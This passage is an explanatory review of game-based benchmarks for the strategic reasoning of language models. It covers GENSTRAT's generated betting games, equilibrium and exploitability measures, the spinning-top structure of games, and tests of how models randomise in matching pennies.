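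Coalition-building requires all these skills together. In the four-player board game So Long Sucker, players can make public deals but can't enforce them. *So Long Sucker* (2024) describes a position in which Red can capture a pile of chips only with Yellow's help. Red offers to return a yellow chip from the pile afterwards. Yellow has to judge whether Red will keep the promise, and Red has to weigh one chip against the value of being believed later. Someone who excels at this is a strong strategist in the ordinary sense, but no two-player zero-sum game could reveal this skill.

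Affonso's results suggest that the omission matters in practice. His 25 models differed far more in cooperation than in coordination and depth of reasoning. His conclusion that models from different companies will be interchangeable in competitive settings goes too far, given the large gaps between models in CodeClash and STAR. But a test made up only of contests would have missed the differences in cooperation.

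Hughes and colleagues concede that general-sum games have no agreed measure of performance, which is the main argument for zero-sum games. Ranking the players doesn't solve this, because a ranking turns a shared problem into a contest. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) shows this with a game in which players contribute to a common target and share the risk if they miss it. Within a single group, the model that contributed least, Qwen3-235B, earned more than its partners. When the researchers simulated a process that favours models with higher relative payoffs, the resulting groups reached the target less often than groups of randomly chosen models. The winner also depended on the comparison group. In larger populations, where models in different groups compete, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

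Zero-sum games remain the better choice for measuring how well a model competes. Measuring strategic capability as a whole also requires other games, even though their scores are harder to interpret.

### Testing every two-by-two game

One response is to ask models to analyse the game instead of counting the points they win. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this for all 144 types of game in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 payoff tables, but every game appears four times because swapping the rows or columns only relabels the actions. Only six of the 144 types are strictly opposed, meaning that one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's.

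The models had to name every equilibrium in which neither player randomises, or answer that there was none. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model were right 98 to 99% of the time, and o3-mini 93%. GPT-4o was right 52% of the time when it answered directly and 80% when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 92% on the 108 types of game with one such equilibrium, 54% on the 18 with two and 35% on the 18 with none.

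Wang and colleagues also rewrote the games as stories about business, law and other subjects, and several models did noticeably worse. On games with no such equilibrium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level. The models also did worse when they had to solve up to ten games together, partly because each added game is another chance to make a mistake. A model that solves 98% of single games would get ten in a row right only 82% of the time.

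A low score on TMGBench is informative, because anyone can find the equilibria by checking, for each of the four cells, whether either player would gain by switching strategies. A high score shows that a model can carry out this check, but not that it can choose well. In the stag hunt, for example, a model gets full marks for naming both equilibria, without having to decide whether to hunt stag or hare.

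### Estimating depth of reasoning

Jia and colleagues had models choose actions, and estimated how many steps of "I think that you think" lay behind the choices. They tested 22 models on 13 games, 30 times each, and told them to maximise their own payoff in most of the games. In their statistical model, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-k player responds to a mixture of lower levels. The probability that a level-k player picks action a is proportional to

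exp(γ × k × U_k(a)),

where U_k(a) is the payoff that the player expects from the action and γ measures how consistently the player follows its expectations. Levels vary around an average, τ, which is the reported depth of reasoning.

No model led in both games. GPT-o1 had the greatest depth in the basic competitive game, at 4.74, while DeepSeek-R1 had only 0.08. In the basic stag hunt, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini tied for first at 3.55, ahead of GPT-o1 at 2.80. The models' written reasoning suggests that this is because GPT-o1 usually guarded against the worst case, whereas DeepSeek-R1 assumed that the other player would pursue its own payoff without trying to do harm. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about six times as much in the competitive game as in the stag hunt, but its depth was lower. However, the competitive game wasn't strictly zero-sum, since the payoffs don't cancel in four of its nine cells.

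These differences in style are informative, but the depth scores are a poor measure of strategic strength. Against a random partner in the basic stag hunt, hunting stag earns 4 on average and hunting hare earns 6, so players at level 1 and above prefer hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, they prefer to defect. Jia and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's high scores in such games to training that favours mutual benefit, yet in both basic games their formula associates greater depth with the less cooperative action.

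The formula also can't represent a player who always hunts stag. Its closest match is a random player, with γ at zero, but then τ has no effect on the predictions and could take any value. Claude 3 Opus has a reported depth of 3.39 in this game, close to the top, but its γ is zero and the fit is no better than chance. It may have trusted its partner every time or chosen at random, and the score is consistent with either.

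## Which properties make a game a good measuring instrument?

Tic-tac-toe is a two-player zero-sum game with a known value, but it can't show which of two careful players is better, because every game between them ends in a draw. A tester therefore has to examine the particular game as well as the kind of game. The table lists the properties to look for.

| Property | What goes wrong without it | How to check it |
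|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Good and bad players get similar scores | Have players of clearly different strength play one another |
| Depth | The best players all reach the maximum score | See whether longer search or more thinking still wins more games |
| Fairness between seats | The seat decides the result | Have equal players meet many times and count wins per seat |
| Freshness | Players remember a solution | Create the game after the models' training has ended |
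| Clear rules | Players lose by misunderstanding the game | Have someone rebuild the game from the written rules and compare |
| Known optimum | Nobody can tell how far the best player falls short | Solve the game by computer |
| Low cost | The tester can't afford enough games | Count the moves and the text per game |

Programs can run several of these checks by playing against themselves. In *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games*, Browne (2021) proposes judging reconstructed rules for old board games this way. He treats a rule set as suspect if its games are very short or very long, favour one side, or often end in draws.

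Browne's examples also show that a single wrong or missing rule can unbalance a game. In 1811 a translator of Carl Linnaeus's notes on the board game Tablut read "likewise the king" as "except the king", and the resulting rules greatly favoured the king's side. At least two historians left a seemingly trivial starting rule out of their accounts of the Māori game Mu Torere, and without it a player can win on the first move. If a language model loses because its rulebook is faulty, the loss will look like bad strategy.

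If the first seat always wins, the usual remedy of swapping seats after each game doesn't help, because every pair of games ends 1–1 regardless of skill. Board-game players often use the pie rule instead. One player makes the opening move and the other decides which side to take, so the first player does best to create an even position. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of the pie rule with search programs of different strengths. In Y, a game about connecting three sides of a board, the rule widened the rating gap between the strongest and weakest programs from 947 to 1,186 points on the larger of two boards. In the smallest version of NoGo, a relative of Go, it made almost no difference.

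A new game is the best protection against memorised solutions. An easier option is to start a familiar game from an unfamiliar position. *Automatic Generation of Alternative Starting Positions for Simple Traditional Board Games* (2014) looks for such positions in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and their variants, and grades their difficulty using players that look different numbers of moves ahead. A model starting from one of these positions can still apply general advice about Connect Four, but it can't use a memorised opening.

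Some of these properties conflict. A computer can solve only fairly small games, and strong players may soon master those. GENSTRAT, for example, solved 27 of its 50 games, but most of the rest, including nearly all the hardest, were too large. Deep games also tend to be long, which makes each result more expensive.

### Strategic depth

Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues (2017), in *Depth in Strategic Games*, treat strategic depth as an objective property of a game. A deep game keeps presenting new problems after many hours of play. They picture the strategies a player can learn as rungs on a ladder. In a shallow game, beginners soon find a simple strategy that wins, so all competent players end up equally strong. In other games, the first useful strategy is so hard to find that everyone stays at the bottom. A good game has rungs all the way up, starting with strategies that a beginner can see.

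Cauwet and colleagues use a definition that turns the ladder into a number. The depth of a game is the length of the longest chain of players in which each wins at least 60% of games against the next. In the Elo system, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a rating gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70 points,

so the depth is roughly the gap between the best player and a beginner, divided by 70. Cauwet and colleagues list depths of at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker. These figures are rough. Some come from posts on mailing lists, and the 2,200-point range that they cite for Go on a small board would give more than 30 levels by the formula, while they list at least 14.

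Poker ranks at the bottom, despite having professional players, because luck decides so much in short sessions that even an expert rarely wins 60% of them. Depth therefore depends on what counts as one game. A player who wins 55% of single games wins about 84% of matches played as the best of 101, so a tester can distinguish more levels of skill in a game of chance by scoring long matches, though this takes more time. Enlarging the board can also increase depth. When Cauwet and colleagues doubled the board of Chinese Dark Chess, in which the pieces start face down, the rating range of the same search programs grew from 271 to 324 points.

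Depth also depends on which players are counted. Cauwet and colleagues show that almost every game is extremely deep if there is no restriction on the players. For example, each player could use its first moves in Go to spell out a number, and resign if the opponent's number is lower. Player 1 then beats player 2, player 2 beats player 3, and so on through a huge chain of players, none of whom can play Go. In *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2019) disagree with Lantz and colleagues for a related reason. One player may be good at long-term planning, another at probability and a third at bluffing, so a game that is deep for one may be shallow for another.

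For measurement, Stephenson and colleagues have the better case. A tester who wants to compare language models needs a game that is deep for language models, whatever its depth for people. Even then, a chain of existing models can't show whether the game has further levels of skill above the best of them. To find out, the tester needs a stronger opponent, such as a specialised program or the same model with more computing time.

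### The spinning top

Ranking players on a ladder suggests that anyone who beats the player one rung down also beats everyone further down. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that this is roughly true of the strongest and weakest players in popular games, but not of those in between. They compare such a game to a spinning top, where height represents strength and the width at each height represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is wide in the middle because mediocre players can have many styles, each good against some others. It narrows upwards because few styles work at the highest level, and downwards because few strategies lose to everyone.

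Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this by constructing strategies that use their early moves to spell out identifying numbers. Once the strategies have identified each other, they can play out any result agreed in advance, so a set of them can form a cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them, and Go allows at least 2^1000. Nobody plays like this, so the proof shows that huge cycles exist, but not that they occur among ordinary players.

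Nash clustering is a way to look for the spinning-top shape in actual results. The procedure computes a Nash equilibrium of the table of results, puts every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster, removes those strategies and repeats. Suppose there are five strategies: a champion that beats all the others, three that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, and one that loses to all the others. The equilibrium of the whole table uses only the champion. With the champion removed, the equilibrium mixes the three cyclic strategies equally, and the losing strategy forms the last cluster. The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, so they are widest in the middle, like a spinning top. If each cluster mixes its members as well as it can, a stronger cluster at least breaks even against a weaker one, though an individual member may still lose to a member of the weaker cluster.

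"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on two small boards each, and StarCraft II. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so the paper relies on samples. For each of the eight board games, it uses about 1,000 players built from search programs with different amounts of look-ahead, including some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, it uses the results of 900 AlphaStar agents. In all nine games, the largest clusters of players were in the middle of the skill range.

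The choice of players explains part of this pattern. Players that lose on purpose helped create the narrow bottom. Programs that search to the end of a game tend to play alike, so removing duplicates leaves fewer of them at the top. In StarCraft II, the early agents lost to nearly all the others because later agents had trained to beat them. However, a separate calculation for tic-tac-toe, which didn't rely on a sample of players, also showed that the guaranteed length of cycles shrinks as players look further ahead.

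If the account is right, a single strength number describes strong players and very weak ones fairly well, but the ranking of players in between depends much more on who else takes part. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a new player who beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a stronger one. To place a model of middling strength, a tester should therefore use varied opponents of about the same strength, because a win over one of them may reflect only a favourable match of styles.

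The reassurance about strong players doesn't apply to every game. In Blotto, where players secretly divide troops between battlefields, the clusters keep growing as players get stronger, because good play mixes more and more strategies. Kuhn poker seems to behave the same way. This matters for language models, which often repeat one action where an equilibrium strategy would randomise.

### How GENSTRAT makes its games

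*GENSTRAT* generates two-player zero-sum betting games, a family that includes Kuhn poker. Its developers wrote separate modules for dealing, betting, auctions, peeking at cards and other events. A random seed determines the deck, the order of the phases and the conditions for moving between phases. Each module includes sentences that explain it, and the program joins these into a rulebook. If models master the current games, the developers can raise a complexity setting to generate harder ones.

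Most random combinations make poor games. The generator played each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejected it if players averaged more than ten moves each, or if the player in one seat won more than 65% of the deals that had a winner. It also rejected games in which too many phases rarely occurred, too many conditions nearly always had the same result, or some branch could never occur. These checks left 2,000 of the 12,351 candidates, and the developers selected 50 that differed as much as possible on six preliminary measures. A game that is fair between random players may still be unfair between skilled ones, so in the tournament every pair of models played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time.

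Game 4643 has a deck of eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player receives three cards and ten chips, and pays three chips into the pot. Certain hands give a player a secret position and a look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first betting round, players can bet all their chips. In the second, each bet is one chip. Before the second round, players may peek at an opposing card at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and then both draw a card. Later phases can include a simultaneous choice between Press, Hold and Bluff, and an exchange of random cards. The hand with the higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three, so a king is worth no more than a ten.

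Dealing six cards leaves two in the deck. After the draw, the players hold all eight between them, so each can work out the other's hand. Peeking just before the draw is therefore a waste, but a player can discover this only by thinking ahead.

To check that the rules were clear, eight language-model auditors and the developers compared all 50 rulebooks with the software. They found omissions or mistakes in 34 rulebooks but no fault in the software. Later checks found a software fault that affected about 1% of matches. In one of these checks, a model from another family rebuilt each game from its rulebook alone, and the developers compared the two versions. They tested this method by secretly changing the rules of ten games. It caught 66 of 68 cases in which the change affected play and flagged no harmless changes. The developers also replayed the four games most likely to be affected, using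 corrected text and software, and no model moved by more than one rank.

### Five kinds of complexity

The developers describe each game on five axes, which they calculated from simulated play without language models. One simulated player moved at random, and the other 100 played better and were the top half of 200 randomly generated strategies.

State space is the logarithm of the number of different situations the two players encounter in 3,000 random deals. A situation includes everything a player knows, such as their own cards, the chips and recent decisions.

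Temporal contingency measures how much the best action depends on what happens next. At each decision, the simulation tries every action in the same 360 contexts, made by combining four ways for the player to continue, nine opponents and ten arrangements of the unseen cards. It then splits the variation in payoffs into three parts:

total variance = variance between actions + variance between contexts + interaction.

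The score is the interaction's share of the total, averaged over decisions. Suppose betting earns 2 chips in one context and 0 in another, while checking earns 1 and −1. Betting is better by 1 chip in both contexts, so the interaction is zero. If checking earned 0 and 2 instead, the better action would depend entirely on the context, and the share would be 100%. However, the developers acknowledge that a game in which players guess a hidden coin toss also scores 100%, so a high score doesn't always mean a game requires planning.

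Opponent dependence is how much the payoff gap between actions typically changes when the opponent changes. Information is how much a search program loses if its simulations ignore its own cards. Precision is how much a player loses by narrowly missing the best action, such as by betting one chip too many. The developers divide the scores on these three axes by the typical spread of results in each game, so that higher stakes alone don't raise them.

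The games spanned only a narrow range on the opponent axis. In every game, choosing the best action against a particular simulated opponent, rather than the best on average against all of them, gained at most 0.05 standard deviations. The models also played single deals with no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits. The benchmark is therefore a better test of planning under uncertainty than of reading an opponent.

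### Do harder games separate models better?

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine played in April and May 2026 and three, including GPT-6 Astra, in September. The developers estimated each model's strength α from the equation

y = α_i − α_j + error,

where y is the number of chips that model i gained minus the number that model j gained. Winning three chips counts as a margin of six, because the opponent loses three. The strengths add up to zero.

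| Model | Strength on all 50 games | Strength on the eight hardest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
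| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips on all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest model, accounts for most of both gaps, but without it the gap still more than doubles, from 1.3 to 2.7. The hard games don't settle the order of the top six models, whose estimates still overlap because of sampling error.

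The developers ranked the games by a weighted sum of the five axes. They derived the weights from the tournament results, giving the most weight to the axes along which the models' strengths diverged most. Games picked this way will tend to show a large gap even if the axes mean little.

They answered the objection with several checks. When they learned the weights from a random half of the games and used them to pick hard games from the other half, the gap was still 5.2 chips on average. Picking the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a measure that uses no results, also gave 5.2. The second check is a little weaker than it looks, because temporal contingency stood out among the five axes only once the results were in. A plain average of the five axes, which avoids that choice, gave a gap of 3.9 chips. The claim that some measurable property of games predicts larger gaps therefore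 survives the objection, but any claim that every kind of complexity does so does not.

Stakes are a more serious problem. If every bet in a game were twice as large, the gap in chips would double without the game becoming a better test. When the developers divided each game's results by their standard deviation under random play, the gap on the hardest games fell from 1.7 to 1.35 times the overall gap. When they divided by the standard deviation of the models' own results instead, it fell to 1.12 times. This second measure is strict, because real differences between models also increase the divisor, but it comes closest to showing how clearly a difference stands out from the luck of the deal, which is what a tester needs to know. By that measure, a tester using the hard games would need only about a fifth fewer matches to tell two models apart.

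The developers also compared high and low thinking budgets for four families of models. All four won more with the high budget, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, which suggests that the games still leave some room for higher scores. But only the largest gain was statistically significant, and it came from three games.

### Capability profiles

A model's average result doesn't show which kinds of games it plays well, so the developers estimated how each model's results change along each axis. Of the 60 combinations of model and axis, 11 showed a significant effect, and six of those involved temporal contingency. When temporal contingency rises by one standard deviation, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra each gain 0.37 chips per game relative to the average model, while Llama 3.3 70B loses 0.63. Gemma 4 31B, a middling model overall, gains 0.19 on games where a player's own cards matter more.

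Some of these effects may have little to do with strategy. Games with a larger state space have longer rulebooks, and the longest is almost 39,000 characters. When the developers controlled for length, Llama 3.3 70B's disadvantage on such games shrank from 0.51 chips to 0.20, so much of the disadvantage may come from trouble with long texts. The temporal effects hardly changed with this adjustment.

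The axes also overlap, since games with a larger state space tend to have higher temporal contingency. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) avoids this problem by arranging ten games in a ladder on which each step changes only one property. Each level also has a second, structurally unrelated game to show whether a result holds across the level or is specific to one game. This design makes failures easier to explain, but once models have learned the games, ten handmade games are harder to replace than generated ones.

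A profile describes a tendency, and play in a single game can differ from it. In one of the simpler GENSTRAT games, which has three cards, everyone knows who holds the queen, so a bet must come from the jack or the king. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out that a player at equilibrium bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called with the queen every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff. It scored −0.95 on that game despite finishing first overall. GPT-5.4 folded the queen when an opponent bet, which was right because bettors in this tournament almost always held the king.

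## How far is a player from perfect play?

GPT-6 Astra's bluff with the jack was sound against an equilibrium opponent but a bad mistake against Llama 3.3 70B. A measure of how well someone plays therefore has to specify the opponent. The two standard measures, regret and exploitability, can use different opponents, so a player can score perfectly on one and terribly on the other.

### Regret and exploitability

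Regret is the amount a player gives up by not choosing the best available action. If u(a, q) is the average payoff of action a against an opponent who plays the strategy q, then

regret(a, q) = (max over b of u(b, q)) − u(a, q).

The formula works for any opponent, but evaluators often use one who plays an equilibrium strategy. Exploitability assumes the most damaging opponent instead. If v is the value of the game to the player and p is the player's whole strategy, then

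exploitability(p) = v − (min over q of u(p, q)).

In the zero-sum game below, each cell shows what the row player wins from the column player.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2 | −1 |
| Second row | −1 | 1 |

A row player who chooses the first row with probability p earns an average of 3p − 1 against the first column and 1 − 2p against the second. The two averages are equal when p is 0.4, at 0.2 each. By the same calculation, the column player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first column 40% of the time. The value of the game is 0.2.

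Against this equilibrium opponent, the first row earns 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and the second earns −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. Every mixture of the two therefore also earns 0.2 and has zero regret. But the mixtures earn very different amounts against an opponent who plays a best response to each one.

| How often the player chooses the first row | Payoff against equilibrium | Payoff against a best response | Exploitability |
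|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always | 0.2 | −1 | 1.2 |

A player who always chooses the first row does exactly as well as a perfect player against an equilibrium opponent, but loses a full point per game to anyone who notices and exploits the habit. Matching a perfect player's result against an equilibrium opponent therefore doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit, though it does rule out some mistakes. For example, if the game had a third row that paid −2 in both columns, anyone who chose it would lose to the equilibrium opponent.

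*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages a program's losses over both seats, so a tester can calculate exploitability without knowing the value of the game. Suppose a program always chooses the first row in the row seat and the first column in the column seat. A best response wins 1 from it in the first case and 2 in the second, for a total of 3 and an average of 1.5. Measured from the value of the game, the program's losses are 1.2 and 1.8, which also total 3 because the value raises one loss and lowers the other by the same amount.

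A match against near-perfect play can understate how exploitable a player is. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker with two betting rounds, a near-equilibrium program beat a program trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a player's moves according to the rewards they bring. The winner took only 30% of what a best response would have won. The trained program was slightly more exploitable than a player who chose every move at random, with total losses across the two seats of 4.78, compared with 4.74 for the random player.

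### Language models against perfect opponents

*GENSTRAT* computed equilibria for 27 of its 50 generated betting games, 26 of them exactly. Ten language models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies, playing each deal from both seats. The five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. No model beat the equilibrium, as theory requires once luck averages out.

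The average for the frontier models has a 95% interval from −0.24 to +0.28 chips, so they could still be making a fair number of mistakes. A sharper test scores each decision by its regret, assuming both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal, which removes the luck of the cards. The developers scored 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. On the easiest third of the benchmark's games, the frontier models chose an action with no regret 98% of the time and the weakest models 89%. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%, but the developers could score only two of those 16 games. GPT-6 Astra had no regret in 99.1% of its decisions overall and in at least 98.6% in each third.

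GPT-6 Astra rarely blunders in the games that a computer can solve, but these figures don't measure whether an opponent could predict it, because when an equilibrium strategy mixes several actions, each of them has zero regret. To test for predictability, the developers gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where every optimal strategy mixes actions. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. The strongest models nearly always chose the action that the equilibrium uses most, while weaker models more often settled on a rarer one.

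The developers conclude that no model mixes its answers in the equilibrium proportions. That is a little too strong for GPT-5.4, whose difference from the equilibrium mixture could be chance. The test is uninformative for three of Google's models because the developers fixed the random seed in their requests, which made the ten answers repeat.

Models seem to lose little by being predictable in these games. A best-responding opponent could gain about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra's play in situations that call for mixing, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. But this calculation assumes that the model plays every other move at equilibrium, so it leaves out what an opponent could gain from mistakes elsewhere. It also covers only games small enough to solve. In the two-by-two game above, a predictable player loses 1.2 points.

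### Exploiting a known opponent

Equilibrium play doesn't take full advantage of weak opponents, so an evaluator may also want to know whether a model can find the best response to an opponent with a known weakness. *GENSTRAT* tests this using complete strategy programs for both seats of 20 games, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. Five models played against these programs, with the opposing program's code and a plain description of its strategy added to the rulebook. Three of the five also played the same deals without this information.

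Disclosure raised winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. In five solved games, the developers could also compute the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored each model from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best.

| Model | Opponent's program disclosed | Opponent's program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
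| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from lucky cards. Four of the five models exploited a program about as fully as possible when given its description, including Gemma 4 31B, which finished in the middle of the tournament. Llama 3.3 70B scored the same with and without the description in these five games, so it apparently couldn't use the information to choose better moves. The midpoint of the scale has no special meaning, so Llama's score of 0.53 doesn't indicate neutral play.

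The experiment separates models that can calculate a best response from one that can't. But each match was again a single deal, so the experiment doesn't test whether any model could discover an opponent's weakness by playing repeatedly.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's incentives. Many people find this counterintuitive, so it is a good test of whether a player understands mixing. Foster used a version of matching pennies from the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which one prize is much larger than the rest. Each cell shows the row player's prize in dollars, then the column player's.

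| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row player chooses bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

If the row player chooses top with probability p, the column player earns 20 − 10p from left and 10 + 10p from right, which are equal when p is one half. The $80 prize doesn't appear in this calculation because the column player never receives it. If the column player chooses left with probability q, the row player earns 10 + 70q from top and 20 − 10q from bottom, which are equal when q is one eighth. Raising the prize from $20 to $80 therefore leaves the row player's equilibrium probability of top at one half, but lowers the column player's probability of left from one half to one eighth.

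All six models responded to their own prize instead. When they reasoned without a source of random numbers, they chose top in 95 to 99.7% of games at the highest prize. People behaved the same way in Goeree and Holt's experiment, where 96% chose top. As the column player, who should choose left 12.5% of the time in equilibrium, the models chose left between 0% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 47% (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) of the time.

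Many of the models worked out the right equilibrium mixture but then argued for a single action. Foster read 68 replies and found this in all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and in all those from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the column seat. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". This reasoning is sound in a single game, because both actions earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, but it makes the model predictable.

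Foster's random-number tool helps separate the decision to randomise from the ability to do so, because all six models could follow prescribed probabilities with it. In the game, the models could ignore the tool, and they differed in how often they used it. The table shows tool use only for the games with unequal equilibrium odds, where the top-left prize was four or eight times the base prize. The other columns also include the games where that prize was twice the base, in which both players choose each option half the time at equilibrium. The opponent's gain is a percentage of its equilibrium payoff.

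| Model | Used the tool | Average distance from equilibrium, without and with the tool (percentage points) | Opponent's gain, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 17.3, 2.2 | 26%, −2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 25.2, 5.4 | 56%, 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 19.5, 4.8 | 24%, 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 22.2, 8.5 | 22%, 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 17.1, 12.0 | 16%, 7% |
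| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 18.5, 19.1 | 24%, 11% |

Gemma 4 is the clearest case of a model that can randomise but often doesn't. It used the tool in every prescribed-probability task and in 98% of games with the smallest prize, but almost stopped using it once the top prize grew. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time, but often with the wrong probabilities. In the column seat, it chose left about 31% of the time instead of the correct 12.5%.

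The estimated gains against GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8 are almost the same, but only the gain against Qwen3.8 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Foster collected four times as many replies from Qwen3.8, so Luna may be just as exploitable.

Showing the models their earlier choices wasn't an adequate substitute for the tool. In sequences of ten choices where the prescribed odds of the two actions were equal, five of the six models switched actions from one choice to the next 80 to 99% of the time, so an opponent who saw the last choice could usually predict the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action. A fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

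*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separates the two skills in another way, using a game in which each player has seven horses of different speeds and secretly picks an unused one each round. The faster horse wins a point, and equal horses split it. Playing the horses in random order is an equilibrium, because every order does equally well on average against a random one. Each round, the software privately suggested a random horse to each model. The stronger of five older models took these suggestions more often when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium, at least against other strong models. Against weaker opponents, they mostly chose their own horses and won. Departing from equilibrium can therefore be a sign of skill if the player is exploiting a predictable opponent.

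Foster's game also shows why distance from equilibrium can differ from distance from safe play. With an $80 prize, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply. The row player's equilibrium mixture guarantees an average of only $15, which it earns if the column player always chooses right. Choosing top one eighth of the time guarantees an average of $18.75. So Foster's figures for the opponent's gain don't measure how much the model loses.

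### Quantal response equilibrium

A player who is slightly wrong about a close decision is different from one who throws away a fortune, but a plain comparison with equilibrium frequencies treats them alike. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that players make mistakes and that expensive mistakes are rarer. In its most common form, the probability of choosing action a is

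P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / (sum over b of exp(λ × U(b))),

where U(a) is the action's average payoff against what the other player actually does. Both players' probabilities must satisfy the formula at once, which makes it an equilibrium. The parameter λ is the precision. At zero, players choose at random, and as it grows they approach a Nash equilibrium. A researcher fits it by finding the value under which the observed choices are most likely.

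For the $80 game, with λ at 0.1 per dollar for both players, the formula predicts that the row player chooses top 84% of the time and the column player chooses left 34% of the time. With λ at 1 per dollar, the predictions are 60% and 13%, much closer to the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 12.5%. Under this theory, a player might respond to the size of its own prize because a larger prize means losing more money by missing a chance to win it.

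A fitted precision, λ, can serve as a score for how reliably a player picks better actions, but its size depends on the unit of payment, so comparing precisions across games requires a common payoff scale. Multiplying every prize by ten has the same effect in the formula as multiplying λ by ten. If precision per dollar is constant, larger stakes should therefore bring play closer to equilibrium. When Foster raised the prizes tenfold, no model's average choices moved by more than 4.4 percentage points.

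The theory also fits the models' choices badly in this game. If both players have the same precision, the theory predicts that the row player chooses top at most about 85% of the time, whatever the value of λ, but all six models chose it more than 94% of the time. Allowing a different precision for each player still doesn't fit Gemini 3.8 Flash, which chose top 99% of the time as the row player and never chose left as the column player. Against a column player who never chooses left, top earns $10 and bottom earns $20, so the formula gives bottom the higher probability.

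The problem is the assumption that players correctly predict each other's choices. The levels of reasoning described earlier fit better. A row player who thinks the column player chooses at random expects to earn $45 on average from top and $15 from bottom, so it chooses top. A column player who expects this chooses right. Foster found that Gemini's written reasoning followed these steps in the two roles. A low fitted precision in such a game could therefore come from mistaken beliefs about the opponent, even if the player's choices are perfectly consistent.

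### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Calculating a best response requires going through the entire game, which is impossible for Go or full-sized poker. Timbers and colleagues replace the calculation with learning. They freeze the player's strategy, which turns the game into a problem for a single learner, and train an adversary to win as much as it can. The adversary can't earn more than a true best response, so

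exploitability(p) ≥ v − u(p, adversary).

The result is a lower bound, which can be far too low if the adversary trains badly.

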